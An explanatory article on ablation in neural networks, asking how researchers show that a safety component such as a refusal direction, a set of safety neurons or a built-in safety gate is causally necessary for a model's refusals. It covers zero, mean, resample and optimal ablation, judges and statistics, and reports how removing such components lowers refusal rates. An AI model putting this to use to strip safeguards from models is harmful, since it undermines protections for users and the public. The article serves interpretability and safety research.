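# Ablating safety components in neural networks: how to show that a safety mechanism is causally necessary

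## What is a safety component, and what does it mean to ablate one?

Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of a system to compare how the system behaves with and without it. In research on neural networks, the part, or component, can be anything researchers can separate from the rest, such as a layer, a single artificial neuron, a pattern in the network's internal activity, or a module that engineers added. A safety component is one that researchers believe supports safe conduct. In language models, the systems behind chatbots, that conduct is most often refusing requests for help with something harmful. Researchers test their belief by ablating the component, since a model that depends on it should then refuse less.

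Ablation comes from neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory of interpreting networks, treats ablating part of a network as the same kind of intervention. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), Hütten, Hölken and colleagues credit Allen Newell with applying the word to technical systems. Newell argued that even the builders of a modular system often do not know what each module contributes, so removing modules is a practical way to find out. Machine-learning papers later made this routine, with tables that compare the full system's score with the scores of versions that each lack one feature. Hütten and colleagues note that researchers mostly use these tables to justify a design after the fact.

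The comparison with the brain has limits. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging claims about network internals, points out that ablation in a network is instantaneous, so the model has no chance to adjust to the missing part. (The guide also describes lesioned brains as unable to adapt, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery of many stroke patients.) An old debate among neuroscientists applies better to networks. Paul Broca tied functions to particular regions, Karl Lashley held that the brain spreads them out, and the answer turned out to depend on the function and the scale of observation. Similarly, a behaviour in a network can seem concentrated when researchers remove large parts and diffuse when they remove small ones.

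### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the model writes an answer by running one forward pass per token.

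Researchers call the vector that travels up through the layers at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the input token's vector, a_k is what attention contributes in layer k, and m_k is what the layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP, contributes. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For every token position, each head computes how much to draw from that position and each earlier one, then copies information across accordingly. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies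 by a second matrix to write the result back. Each number between the two multiplications is the activation of one neuron. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every input.

Because the stream is a sum, removing a head or an MLP means deleting or replacing one of the terms in that sum. This also changes later terms, because later layers compute their contributions from the altered stream. Sometimes those layers partly make up for the loss within the same forward pass, which researchers call self-repair.

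A component can also be a direction in the space of a network's activations. The activations at one point in the network form a vector with thousands of entries, and models often encode a concept as movement along a particular line through that vector space. The line need not match any single neuron. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of the vector that lies along it. If r is a vector of length one that points in the direction, the activation h becomes h − (h·r)r. For example, if h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the information in the first coordinate and keeps the second. Directions became popular partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so silencing one neuron can disturb more than the behaviour under study.

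### Components found and components designed

Most safety components in the literature were discovered in models that had already been trained. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, which adjusts billions of weights, and researchers then search the model for the parts responsible for the refusals. The best-known example is the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe it as the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers. They warn that a direction that can push a model towards or away from refusal need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

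Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for smaller components. In each of ten models that read both text and images, they found between 48 and 130 neurons, around 0.01% of the total, that made the model refuse fewer harmful text requests when ablated together. They use "neuron" broadly, for any single channel in an MLP or in the output of an attention layer.

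Developers build other safety components deliberately, such as a separate classifier that screens requests or answers, or a gate inside the network. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) added a gate to a Llama model with about one billion parameters. Halfway up its layers, they inserted a module that reads the prompt and sets a single bit, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. They then trained the upper layers on pairs of examples with the same prompt. In each pair, one example had the bit set to 1 and a helpful answer, and the other had the bit set to 0 and a refusal. Only the bit distinguished the two inputs, so the upper layers had to learn to follow it.

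A direction or a set of neurons may turn out to have no role in safety. Feng and colleagues know what they meant their bit to do, but the rest of the network may have other ways to refuse. Before they added anything, their model already refused 42% of the harmful prompts in one test set.

### Why a probe is not enough

The usual first step in a search is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a prompt is harmful, that layer contains the information. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this does not show that the model uses it. The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harmful prompts, such as particular vocabulary. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A sufficiently flexible probe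 can also score well by fitting noise.

A probe that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may have located the model's recognition of harm rather than its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at a slightly later position cluster by whether the model refuses. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that, in models that take speech as input, what a probe can decode differs from what the model causally uses. Some researchers now limit their claims for this reason. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, confines its claims to behaviour mainly because its evidence from inside the model was correlational.

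An intervention gets around the problem by setting the component's value by hand. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe this in the notation of causal inference. Let Y(x) be the model's output on input x, and let C be the component. The effect of ablation is

Y(x | do(C = c)) − Y(x)

where "do" means that the researcher overwrites C with the value c, whatever the earlier layers would have produced, and lets everything downstream run on from there. The replacement c may be zero, an average, or a value from another input. Suppose that harmful wording drives both the component and the refusal, but along separate routes. Across prompts the two will correlate strongly, yet overwriting the component will leave the refusal where it was. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well, because researchers can run the same model on the same input twice and change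 nothing but C. A drop in refusal is then evidence that the component is causally necessary for it, which is a separate matter from whether the component would suffice to produce refusal by itself.

Many more neurons can correlate with a model's refusals than the model uses to refuse. Li and colleagues trained their probe to separate harmful requests that the model had refused from safe ones that it had answered, so that the probe would track the model's behavior more than the prompt's topic. It still flagged 1,800 to 2,300 candidate neurons per model. They tested up to 500 of the highest-ranked candidates by intervention, one at a time, and confirmed between 34 and 76 in the first round. Some of the rest may still contribute to refusal, because a neuron would also fail this test if its effect were small or if other components could take over its role.

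### Three operations under one name

Researchers use the word ablation for three operations, and the results are not interchangeable.

One way to ablate a component is to switch it off while a trained model runs. The researcher leaves the weights unchanged and overwrites the component's activations during the forward pass, as McGrath and colleagues did with attention layers and Li and colleagues did with neurons. This shows whether the model, as trained, relies on the component for the tested inputs.

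Another is to edit the weights of the finished model, usually by setting some of them to zero. The change is lasting and applies to every input, so it shows whether the behaviour survives the loss of those parameters. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that disabled text safety by perturbing about 3% of a model's parameters. Editing weights is sometimes equivalent to switching off. For example, fixing a neuron's activation at zero everywhere has the same effect as zeroing the weights that carry its output onward. But no fixed edit of the weights can reproduce an intervention that takes its replacement value from another prompt or applies at only one token position.

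Finally, developers train a new model without the component and compare it with the full one, which is the comparison that ablation tables in machine-learning papers usually report. This shows whether a model needs the component to acquire the behaviour, and so whether the component is worth building in. It doesn't show how the original model works, because the new model may have learned another way to produce the behaviour during training. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) examined an intermediate case, in which trained networks were damaged and then trained further to see how far they recovered.

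How important a component appears seems to depend on whether it is removed before training or damaged afterward. Hütten and colleagues provide an example in their study of DETR, a transformer that finds objects in photographs. DETR's developers had removed parts before training, and accuracy fell by only 3.9 points when they left out the whole encoder, the half of the network that processes the image. From those ablations, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention would matter least of the parts they planned to damage. They then zeroed random shares of the weights in the trained model. Zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention lowered a measure of how well the model places its boxes by 39 points, more than the same damage to any other part, while damaging one of the decoder's attention mechanisms had almost no effect. The comparison is loose because the two sets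 of experiments used different scores and different amounts of damage. Still, a good explanation is that the network can learn to work without an encoder if it is trained without one, but had no chance to do so when the weights were zeroed after training.

The safety bit of Feng and colleagues shows the same thing for refusal. Their model refused 99.5% of 200 harmful prompts with the module working normally and 39.0% when they forced the bit to "safe". A separate model that they fine-tuned without the module refused 55.0%. The module therefore appears to contribute about 60 points by the first comparison and about 45 by the second. Part of the difference probably arises because forcing the bit to "safe" signals the upper layers to help, in addition to withholding a warning. Feng and colleagues also trained the comparison model only on the helpful answers, without the refusals.

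### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer. Both depend on a judge, which may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a trained classifier, or another language model that labels each answer.

The attack success rate has to be measured separately from the refusal rate, because a model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving harmful help. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives harmful help on 15, and produces garbled or irrelevant text on the other 25. Its refusal rate is 60% and its attack success rate is 15%. The share of unusable answers can be large. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful, all from fairly small models.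 Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, and in 51.5% the model had avoided the language or failed to produce a usable answer. This matters for ablation because damage to a model's general competence can lower its refusal rate without making it any more willing to help with harm.

The choice of judge can also determine the result. Li and colleagues scored the same ablations with a list of 17 refusal phrases and with GPT-4o. For one model, Gemma-4-31B, the refusal rate on 200 questions fell by 23.5 points when scored with the phrase list and by 2.0 points when scored with GPT-4o. The ablation had mostly removed the stock phrases, and the model kept refusing in other words. They also instructed GPT-4o to count a vague non-answer as a refusal, which a stricter judge would not do.

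A model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful prompt, so careful studies also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Feng and colleagues' intact model refused 99.5% of harmful prompts but answered only about a third of the harmless ones in the same test set. Those harmless prompts are deliberately tricky (one asks how to kill a Python process, a routine programming task), but the model without the module answered 84.8% of them.

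### Reading a difference

Any two measurements of refusal will differ a little by chance, because the researcher has tested only a sample of the requests that people might make. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests before ablation and 80 of the same 100 afterwards, with 12 requests changing from refusal to compliance and 2 changing the other way. The null hypothesis is that the ablation has no overall effect on refusal, in which case each of these 14 changes was equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Fourteen coin tosses split 12 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 1.3% of the time, so p = 0.013. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

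Because the p-value does not give the size of the effect, researchers also report a confidence interval, a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the example, the drop is 10 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 17 points. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true drop. With 400 requests and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to roughly 6.5 to 13.5 points. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. If the judge mistakes garbled text for compliance, the whole interval shifts, and the p-value would not reveal the error.

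The null hypothesis can also be that a neuron affects refusal no more than an ordinary neuron does, rather than that it has no effect. Li and colleagues tested against this baseline because overwriting almost any neuron changes a model's output slightly. They measured the effect of overwriting 300 control neurons from outside their pool of candidates, then calculated each candidate's p-value from how far its effect exceeded the controls' average, relative to the spread among the controls.

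## When is a component causally necessary for safe behaviour?

A component is causally necessary for a safety behaviour to the extent that the behaviour weakens when researchers remove the component and leave the rest of the network's machinery as it was. If S(x) is the safety score of the model's answer to request x, the necessity of component C is

N(C) = E[S(x)] − E[S(x | do(C = c))]

Here E is the average over a chosen set of requests, and do(C = c) again means overwriting the component with the value c. If S is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer, N is the drop in the refusal rate.

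Suppose a model has two independent detectors for harmful requests. The first catches 90% of the harmful requests in a test set, the second catches 80%, and the model refuses whenever either one fires. Both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of the requests, so the intact model refuses 98%. If a researcher removes only the first detector by preventing it from firing, the refusal rate falls by 18 points to 80%. Removing only the second lowers the rate by 8 points to 90%, and removing both lowers it by 98 points to zero.

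A different set of requests can change these numbers completely. If attackers learn to word their requests so that the second detector never fires, but the first still catches 90% of them, removing the first lowers the share of requests caught by 90 percentage points. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cautions that experiments that overwrite activations support no conclusions about prompts unlike the ones tested.

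The replacement value matters as much. Suppose the researcher replaces the first detector's output with its output on another harmful request, chosen at random, rather than silencing the detector. The detector still fires 90% of the time, though which requests it fires on is now random, and the model still refuses 98% of requests. The measured necessity is now zero, even though the detector and the requests are the same.

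The measured effect also depends on the score used. Suppose a third of the requests the model stops refusing get answers too vague to help anyone. Removing the first detector then lowers the refusal rate by 18 points but raises the attack success rate by only 12.

Necessity also comes in degrees. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, divides the effect of replacing a component by the intact model's score. A component whose replacement eliminates the behaviour therefore scores 1.0. On this scale, the first detector scores about 0.18, the second 0.08 and the pair 1.0.

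### Averages and single requests

An average drop of 18 points can come from a large effect on some requests rather than a small effect on all of them. In the example, the first detector is necessary for the 18% of requests that it alone catches and makes no difference to the others. An average can also hide effects that cancel. In the earlier example of 100 requests, removing the component changed 12 from refusal to compliance and 2 from compliance to refusal, so the component was necessary for 12 refusals and was preventing 2 others.

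Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think this difference undermines many claims of necessity. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association (do these activations correlate with refusal?) through intervention (does changing them change the refusal rate?) to counterfactuals (would the model have refused this particular request if the activations had been different?). Ablation studies usually report average effects, which belong to the middle rung. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the top rung and consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

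This seems too pessimistic for ablation, since researchers can run the same request with and without the component. If the model chooses its words at random, they can reuse the same random numbers in both runs. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter. Researchers can therefore usually check whether this model would have refused this request without this component. They can't check this way whether the result carries over to new requests, or whether the component is the only route to refusal, and Joshi and colleagues are right that papers often assume both are true.

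### Total and direct effects

"Leaving the rest as it was" can mean two things. Researchers can leave the later parts of the network free to respond to the ablation, or they can freeze those parts at the values they had in the intact run. McGrath and colleagues show that an ordinary ablation measures the total effect, with later parts free to respond. The direct effect is

Y(x | do(C = c, M = m(x))) − Y(x)

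where M is every other component and m(x) is the set of values those components took on the same input before the ablation.

Suppose a component adds 3 to the model's score for starting a refusal, and a later component reads its output and adds another 2. Ablating the first component lowers the score by 5, the total effect. If we freeze the later component's output, the same ablation lowers the score by 3, the direct effect. The remaining 2 is the indirect effect.

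Necessity, as defined above, concerns a component's total effect on behaviour. Ranking components by direct effect would give a different list. In a model with 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, while the very last layers had only direct effects. A component that recognises harm while the model is still reading the request could therefore be essential to refusal without contributing directly to the output. The total effect can also be near zero when the direct effect is large, for example when a later layer cancels what the component writes or when self-repair makes up for its loss.

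### Necessary for everything

A component can be necessary for refusal without having anything to do with safety. If the layer that turns words into vectors is zeroed, the model stops refusing because it can no longer process the prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the whole residual stream at the end of a layer as a causal bottleneck, since all the information has to pass through it. Deleting it would give a necessity score of 1.0 for refusal, but also for unrelated abilities such as arithmetic and French.

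Oxygen has a similar role in a forest fire. The fire needs oxygen, but Halpern and Pearl (2005) note in *Causes and Explanations* that people normally treat it as background and would count it as a cause only in unusual cases, such as fires on Mount Everest. To tell whether a network component causes safe behaviour or is only a background condition, researchers need an intervention that changes one thing at a time.

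Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations encode that the text is in English, that it concerns a landmark and that it states a location, and zeroing a component can disrupt any of these. Replacing the activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. A similar test for refusal would pair each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words. Replacing the output of a component that handles grammar would then have little effect, because its output would be almost the same for both requests.

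### Necessary or sufficient

Copying activations between two runs can also test sufficiency, meaning whether restoring or activating a component alone can produce the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the test for necessity noising and the test for sufficiency denoising. In noising, researchers copy a component's activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, and see whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, they copy in the opposite direction and see whether the behaviour returns.

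Neither result implies the other. The two imaginary detectors form an OR gate, since either is enough to trigger refusal. If a researcher silences both, restoring only the first raises the refusal rate from 0% to 90%, and restoring only the second raises it to 80%. Removing them one at a time lowered the rate by only 18 and 8 points. An AND gate has the opposite pattern. Suppose a model refuses only when one component detects a dangerous subject and another detects that the user wants instructions. Removing either component eliminates refusal, and if both are removed, restoring only one does not bring it back.

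Sufficiency is also easier to show for late components. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, an activation copied from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers computed in the original run. A late component that restores refusal may therefore only be passing on a result that much earlier layers computed.

### Two causes, each enough

Because the detectors are independent, they divide the harmful requests as follows.

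| Detectors that fire | Share of requests | Effect of removing one detector |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | The model still refuses |
| Only the first | 18% | Removing the first ends the refusal |
| Only the second | 8% | Removing the second ends the refusal |
| Neither | 2% | None, since the model never refused |

In the 72% of cases where both detectors fire, the refusal is overdetermined, meaning that either detector alone would have been enough to cause it. Removing each detector separately lowers the refusal rate by a total of only 26 points, while removing both lowers it by 98. The 72-point difference comes from the overdetermined refusals, which still occur when only one detector is removed.

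Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes the but-for test that courts use, under which A is a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when either of two detectors is enough to make the model refuse. The model would still have refused without either one, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though the refusal plainly had a cause.

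Mueller warns that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes like these. Testing pairs would help, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and no one can test every larger group. Mueller suggests searching step by step, using more varied prompts, and activating components as well as removing them. Factorial designs, which test every combination of present and absent components, are practical when there are only a few.

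It isn't clear how often the problem arises in this pure form. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Components' effects usually add together, so removing any one of them has some detectable effect. However, researchers already knew of backup components that take over only after an ablation.

Philosophers have proposed several replacements for the but-for test. J. L. Mackie suggested in 1965 that causes are typically INUS conditions: insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The first detector's firing is one example. It is insufficient for refusal because the model also needs working machinery to turn the signal into words. The firing and the machinery are sufficient together, and the firing is a necessary part of that combination. But the combination is unnecessary, because the second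 detector can trigger the same machinery. Mackie's account explains why both detectors matter, but it doesn't provide a quantity to measure.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, the cause of one particular event, is closer to an experiment. It requires that the cause and the effect both happened, and that the effect depends on the cause under some contingency, which may differ from what actually happened. The contingency must not disturb the process by which the cause worked, and the cause must contain no superfluous parts. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Each match is a cause, because the fire depends on it in the contingency where the other arsonist does nothing. The equivalent test in the model is to silence the second detector before testing the first, which then makes a difference of 90 points.

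Halpern later tightened the definition so that other variables may be held only at their actual values. Under this version, the cause of an overdetermined refusal is the pair of detectors, and each detector is only part of that cause, which matches the result of removing both. The tighter definition also handles backups. Suppose the second detector activates only when the first is inactive. An ordinary ablation of the first changes nothing, but removing it while holding the second at its actual, inactive value ends the refusal. McGrath and colleagues compute direct effects in much the same way, by freezing everything else, and they suggest that actual causation may help to decide which component to credit.

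There is still no agreement on the right definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) uses Halpern and Pearl's own examples to argue for a rival account based on sufficiency. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition correct and settles for showing that one is useful. Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on how the researcher divides up the system, as *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) emphasises. If the researcher treats the two detectors as a single component, that component is fully necessary and the puzzle no longer arises.

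James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives the account of causation closest to what ablation studies do. On this account, roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, possibly with other variables held at chosen values. Both detectors count as causes, since each makes a difference when the other is silent. Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, part of an online set of standards for research on network internals, stresses that the intervention must also be surgical, affecting Y only through X, and that the relationship should hold over a range of interventions.

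Zeroing a component seems to meet the surgical requirement. The website says it may not, because an unnatural zero can set off odd reactions further along, but those reactions still run through the component. A better objection is that testing a component at a value it never takes may reveal little about the values it does take. The website also recommends adding increasing amounts of noise, and treats a sudden threshold in the response as a sign of a fragile or confounded relationship. This would wrongly count against a detector, which is supposed to have a threshold.

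### Do researchers state their assumptions?

In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu argue that most researchers leave out the assumptions behind their causal claims. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to establish the claim. For example, a researcher who says a component is the route to refusal assumes there is no parallel route. Lin and Liu chose ten well-known papers on network internals, and one person coded each paper on four questions.

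| Question | Results for ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | 0 explicit with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partial, 7 no |
| Does a performance measure stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

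Their last question is about treating a large ablation effect, for example, as proof of a mechanism without explaining why the effect would prove it. They propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

The counts are weaker evidence for the pattern than they appear. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and don't claim that they represent the field. They then had two people code 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether the main text had such a section. The coders also often disagreed about whether papers disclosed assumptions at all (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take this as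 further support, since clear disclosures would be easy to code, but an ambiguous coding rule would produce the same disagreement.

Their argument comes from economics, though, and does not rest on the counts. Economists state their assumptions because they often have to infer causes without being able to intervene. Someone who ablates a component can intervene, so measuring the ablation's effect on those requests takes few assumptions beyond a reliable judge and an adequate sample. In the two-detector model, the 18-point drop is real whether or not the researcher knows about the second detector.

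The assumptions become important when the researcher also claims to know where the model makes its decision. Lin and Liu's best example is a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour in the expected way by overwriting what seemed to be the right direction. Overwriting an orthogonal direction produced the same change, so the result did not identify which direction the model used.

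Joshi and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. Words like "encodes", for example, can imply causation.

### What published criteria allow researchers to claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I1 — Necessity* requires researchers to show that ablating the component reliably weakens the behaviour under at least two methods of removal, on at least 30 to 50 prompts, with an estimate of the variation. They should report the methods, the metric, the size of each effect and the number of prompts. Meeting this criterion only makes a component "causally suggestive". To call a mechanism supported, researchers must also show sufficiency.

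Fifty prompts are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. Removing the first detector would change about 9 refusals out of 50, all in the same direction, and the coin-toss calculation from the previous section gives p = 0.004. Removing the second would change about 4, which gives p = 0.125. A researcher could easily dismiss a working detector on that evidence. The criterion also sets no minimum effect and requires no comparison with other behaviours, so a layer that every behaviour depends on would meet it.

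Requiring sufficiency does not fully solve this. In an AND gate each component is necessary and none is sufficient alone, while in an OR gate each is sufficient and none is necessary. A single component is most likely to pass both tests if everything flows through it, which is also when it is least likely to be specific to safety. It makes more sense to require that the whole group of components a researcher believes is responsible be sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, applies its standard to such a group, or circuit. Restoring the circuit should bring the behaviour back, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve the behaviour, and the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the circuit.

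## How is a component removed, and can the method change the answer?

A component in a running model always has some value, so removing it means replacing that value with another. The choice of replacement can determine whether the component appears necessary. Suppose a neuron's activation a is 5 on every harmful request and 3 on every harmless one. Refusal depends only on the score 2a − 7, and the model refuses when the score is above zero. The score is 3 on harmful requests and −1 on harmless ones, so the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one.

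The table shows what happens under four common methods. Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on request x, x′ is a random request from a set that is half harmful and half harmless, and π(x) is a harmless request worded as closely as possible to x.

| Method | Replacement for a(x) | Value in the example | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | a(x) | 5 or 3 | 100% | 0% |
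| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean ablation | E[a(x′)] | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Resample ablation | a(x′) | 5 or 3, at random | 50% | 50% |
| Matched harmless input | a(π(x)) | 3 | 0% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only harmful requests would find the neuron fully necessary under zero ablation, irrelevant under mean ablation and partly necessary under resample ablation. Testing harmless requests as well explains why these results differ. The intact model's refusal rate is 100 percentage points higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and all four methods reduce that gap to zero. The model therefore needs this neuron to distinguish the two kinds of request. The replacement value determines only how often the model refuses once it can't distinguish them.

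### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation shows what the model would do if the component contributed nothing, but zero may not be a neutral value. The neuron in the example is never 0 on a real request, so zeroing it produces activations that did not occur in training, which researchers call off-distribution.

Suppose the model in the example instead refuses whenever a differs from 3 by more than 1. It still refuses at 5 and answers at 3, so it treats every real request as before. Zero differs from 3 by more than 1, so the model keeps refusing under zero ablation and the neuron looks irrelevant. The mean, 4, differs from 3 by exactly 1, so mean ablation ends refusal. The two methods have swapped results, although no test of the intact model could distinguish the new rule from the old one.

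Mean ablation shows what the model would do if the component gave the same average output for every request. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a component's output with its mean or with a resampled value deletes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a head also does routine grammatical work that is the same for every request, both methods preserve that work.

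The result of mean ablation depends on which requests the researcher averages over. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on harmless requests and 5 on harmful ones, and the model refuses only when the activation is above 3.5. If a share p of the requests are harmful, the mean is 3 + 2p, so the model keeps refusing only if p is above one quarter. Averaging over harmless requests alone gives 3 and ends refusal. Two researchers could therefore both report "mean ablation" of the same neuron and reach opposite conclusions. The mean can also be off-distribution. If half the requests are harmful, it is 4, a value the neuron never takes.

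Even when mean ablation harms performance, the loss of information may not be the cause. Replacing an output x with its mean x̄ shifts the residual stream by x̄ − x, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any shift of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. For each block, they compared the real shift with one whose entries had been shuffled, which kept its size but not its relation to what the block had computed. Averaged over the blocks of the smallest MambaVision model, the two reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the difference of −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In a pure transformer, DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the test can detect lost content. However, either kind of ablation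 reduced MambaVision's accuracy by only about 0.34 points per block, which left little room for a difference.

Resample ablation shows what the model would do if the component were responding to some other request. Every replacement is a value the component really produces, which avoids the most obvious off-distribution problem. However, as with the two detectors, drawing the replacements only from other harmful requests would leave the refusal rate unchanged. In the example, the model either refuses a request or doesn't, depending on which value the researcher draws, so the 50% refusal rate doesn't mean that the neuron is responsible for half of each refusal. Mechanistic Validity adds that resampling may understate the effects of heads whose outputs are correlated, presumably because the heads left alone still carry much of the same signal.

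### A value from a matched harmless request

Copying in the activation from a matched harmless request shows what the model would do if this component responded as though the request were harmless while the rest of the model processed the real request. As with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the replacement should change little else, so for refusal this is the most targeted of the methods.

This method requires good pairs, though. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that building pairs takes human ingenuity, and that there may be no suitable way to do it for broad behaviours. They also classify the method as a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the original request. For example, a harmless rewording of a question about explosives might still mention chemistry, and the component could still pass that information on. In a total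 ablation, such as zero, mean or resample ablation, the replacement does not depend on the request.

Replacing a component's output with its value from a matched harmless request can add evidence that the request is safe, as well as remove evidence of harm. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above zero, and two components each contribute 0.5 to that score on a harmful request and −1 on the matched harmless one. Zeroing one component on the harmful request lowers the total from 1 to 0.5, so the model still refuses. Replacing its output with the harmless value lowers the total to −0.5, so the model answers. Each component therefore looks unnecessary under zero ablation but necessary under replacement.

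*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, with the same arithmetic, that such cases exist for any number of components above one. It also reports a trained network in which copying in a value at one site changed the output, but ablating that site left most answers correct. Both results can be true of the same component, because zeroing is closer to a test of whether refusal survives without the component, while substituting the harmless value tests whether the component can switch refusal off.

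### The best constant

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component passed to later layers about the request. Spoofing occurs when the replacement inserts false information, which can make the model treat the request as a different one or leave it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

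Their method therefore replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = argmin_c E[L(M(x; a = c), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a = c) is its output with the component fixed at c, and L is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge. Researchers usually start with c at the mean and use gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss. The result shows how well the model could perform without any information from the component.

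No total ablation can produce a smaller average loss than replacing the component's output with the best constant, meaning the one that gives the lowest average loss. The replacement in a total ablation ignores the request, so it amounts to a constant drawn at random, perhaps always the same one. The average loss over those draws can't be lower than the loss with the best constant.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives someone an apple, the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the older methods on this task therefore came from poor replacement values.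 Optimal ablation also produced the ranking of components closest to the one produced by replacing their values with those from a matched input. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

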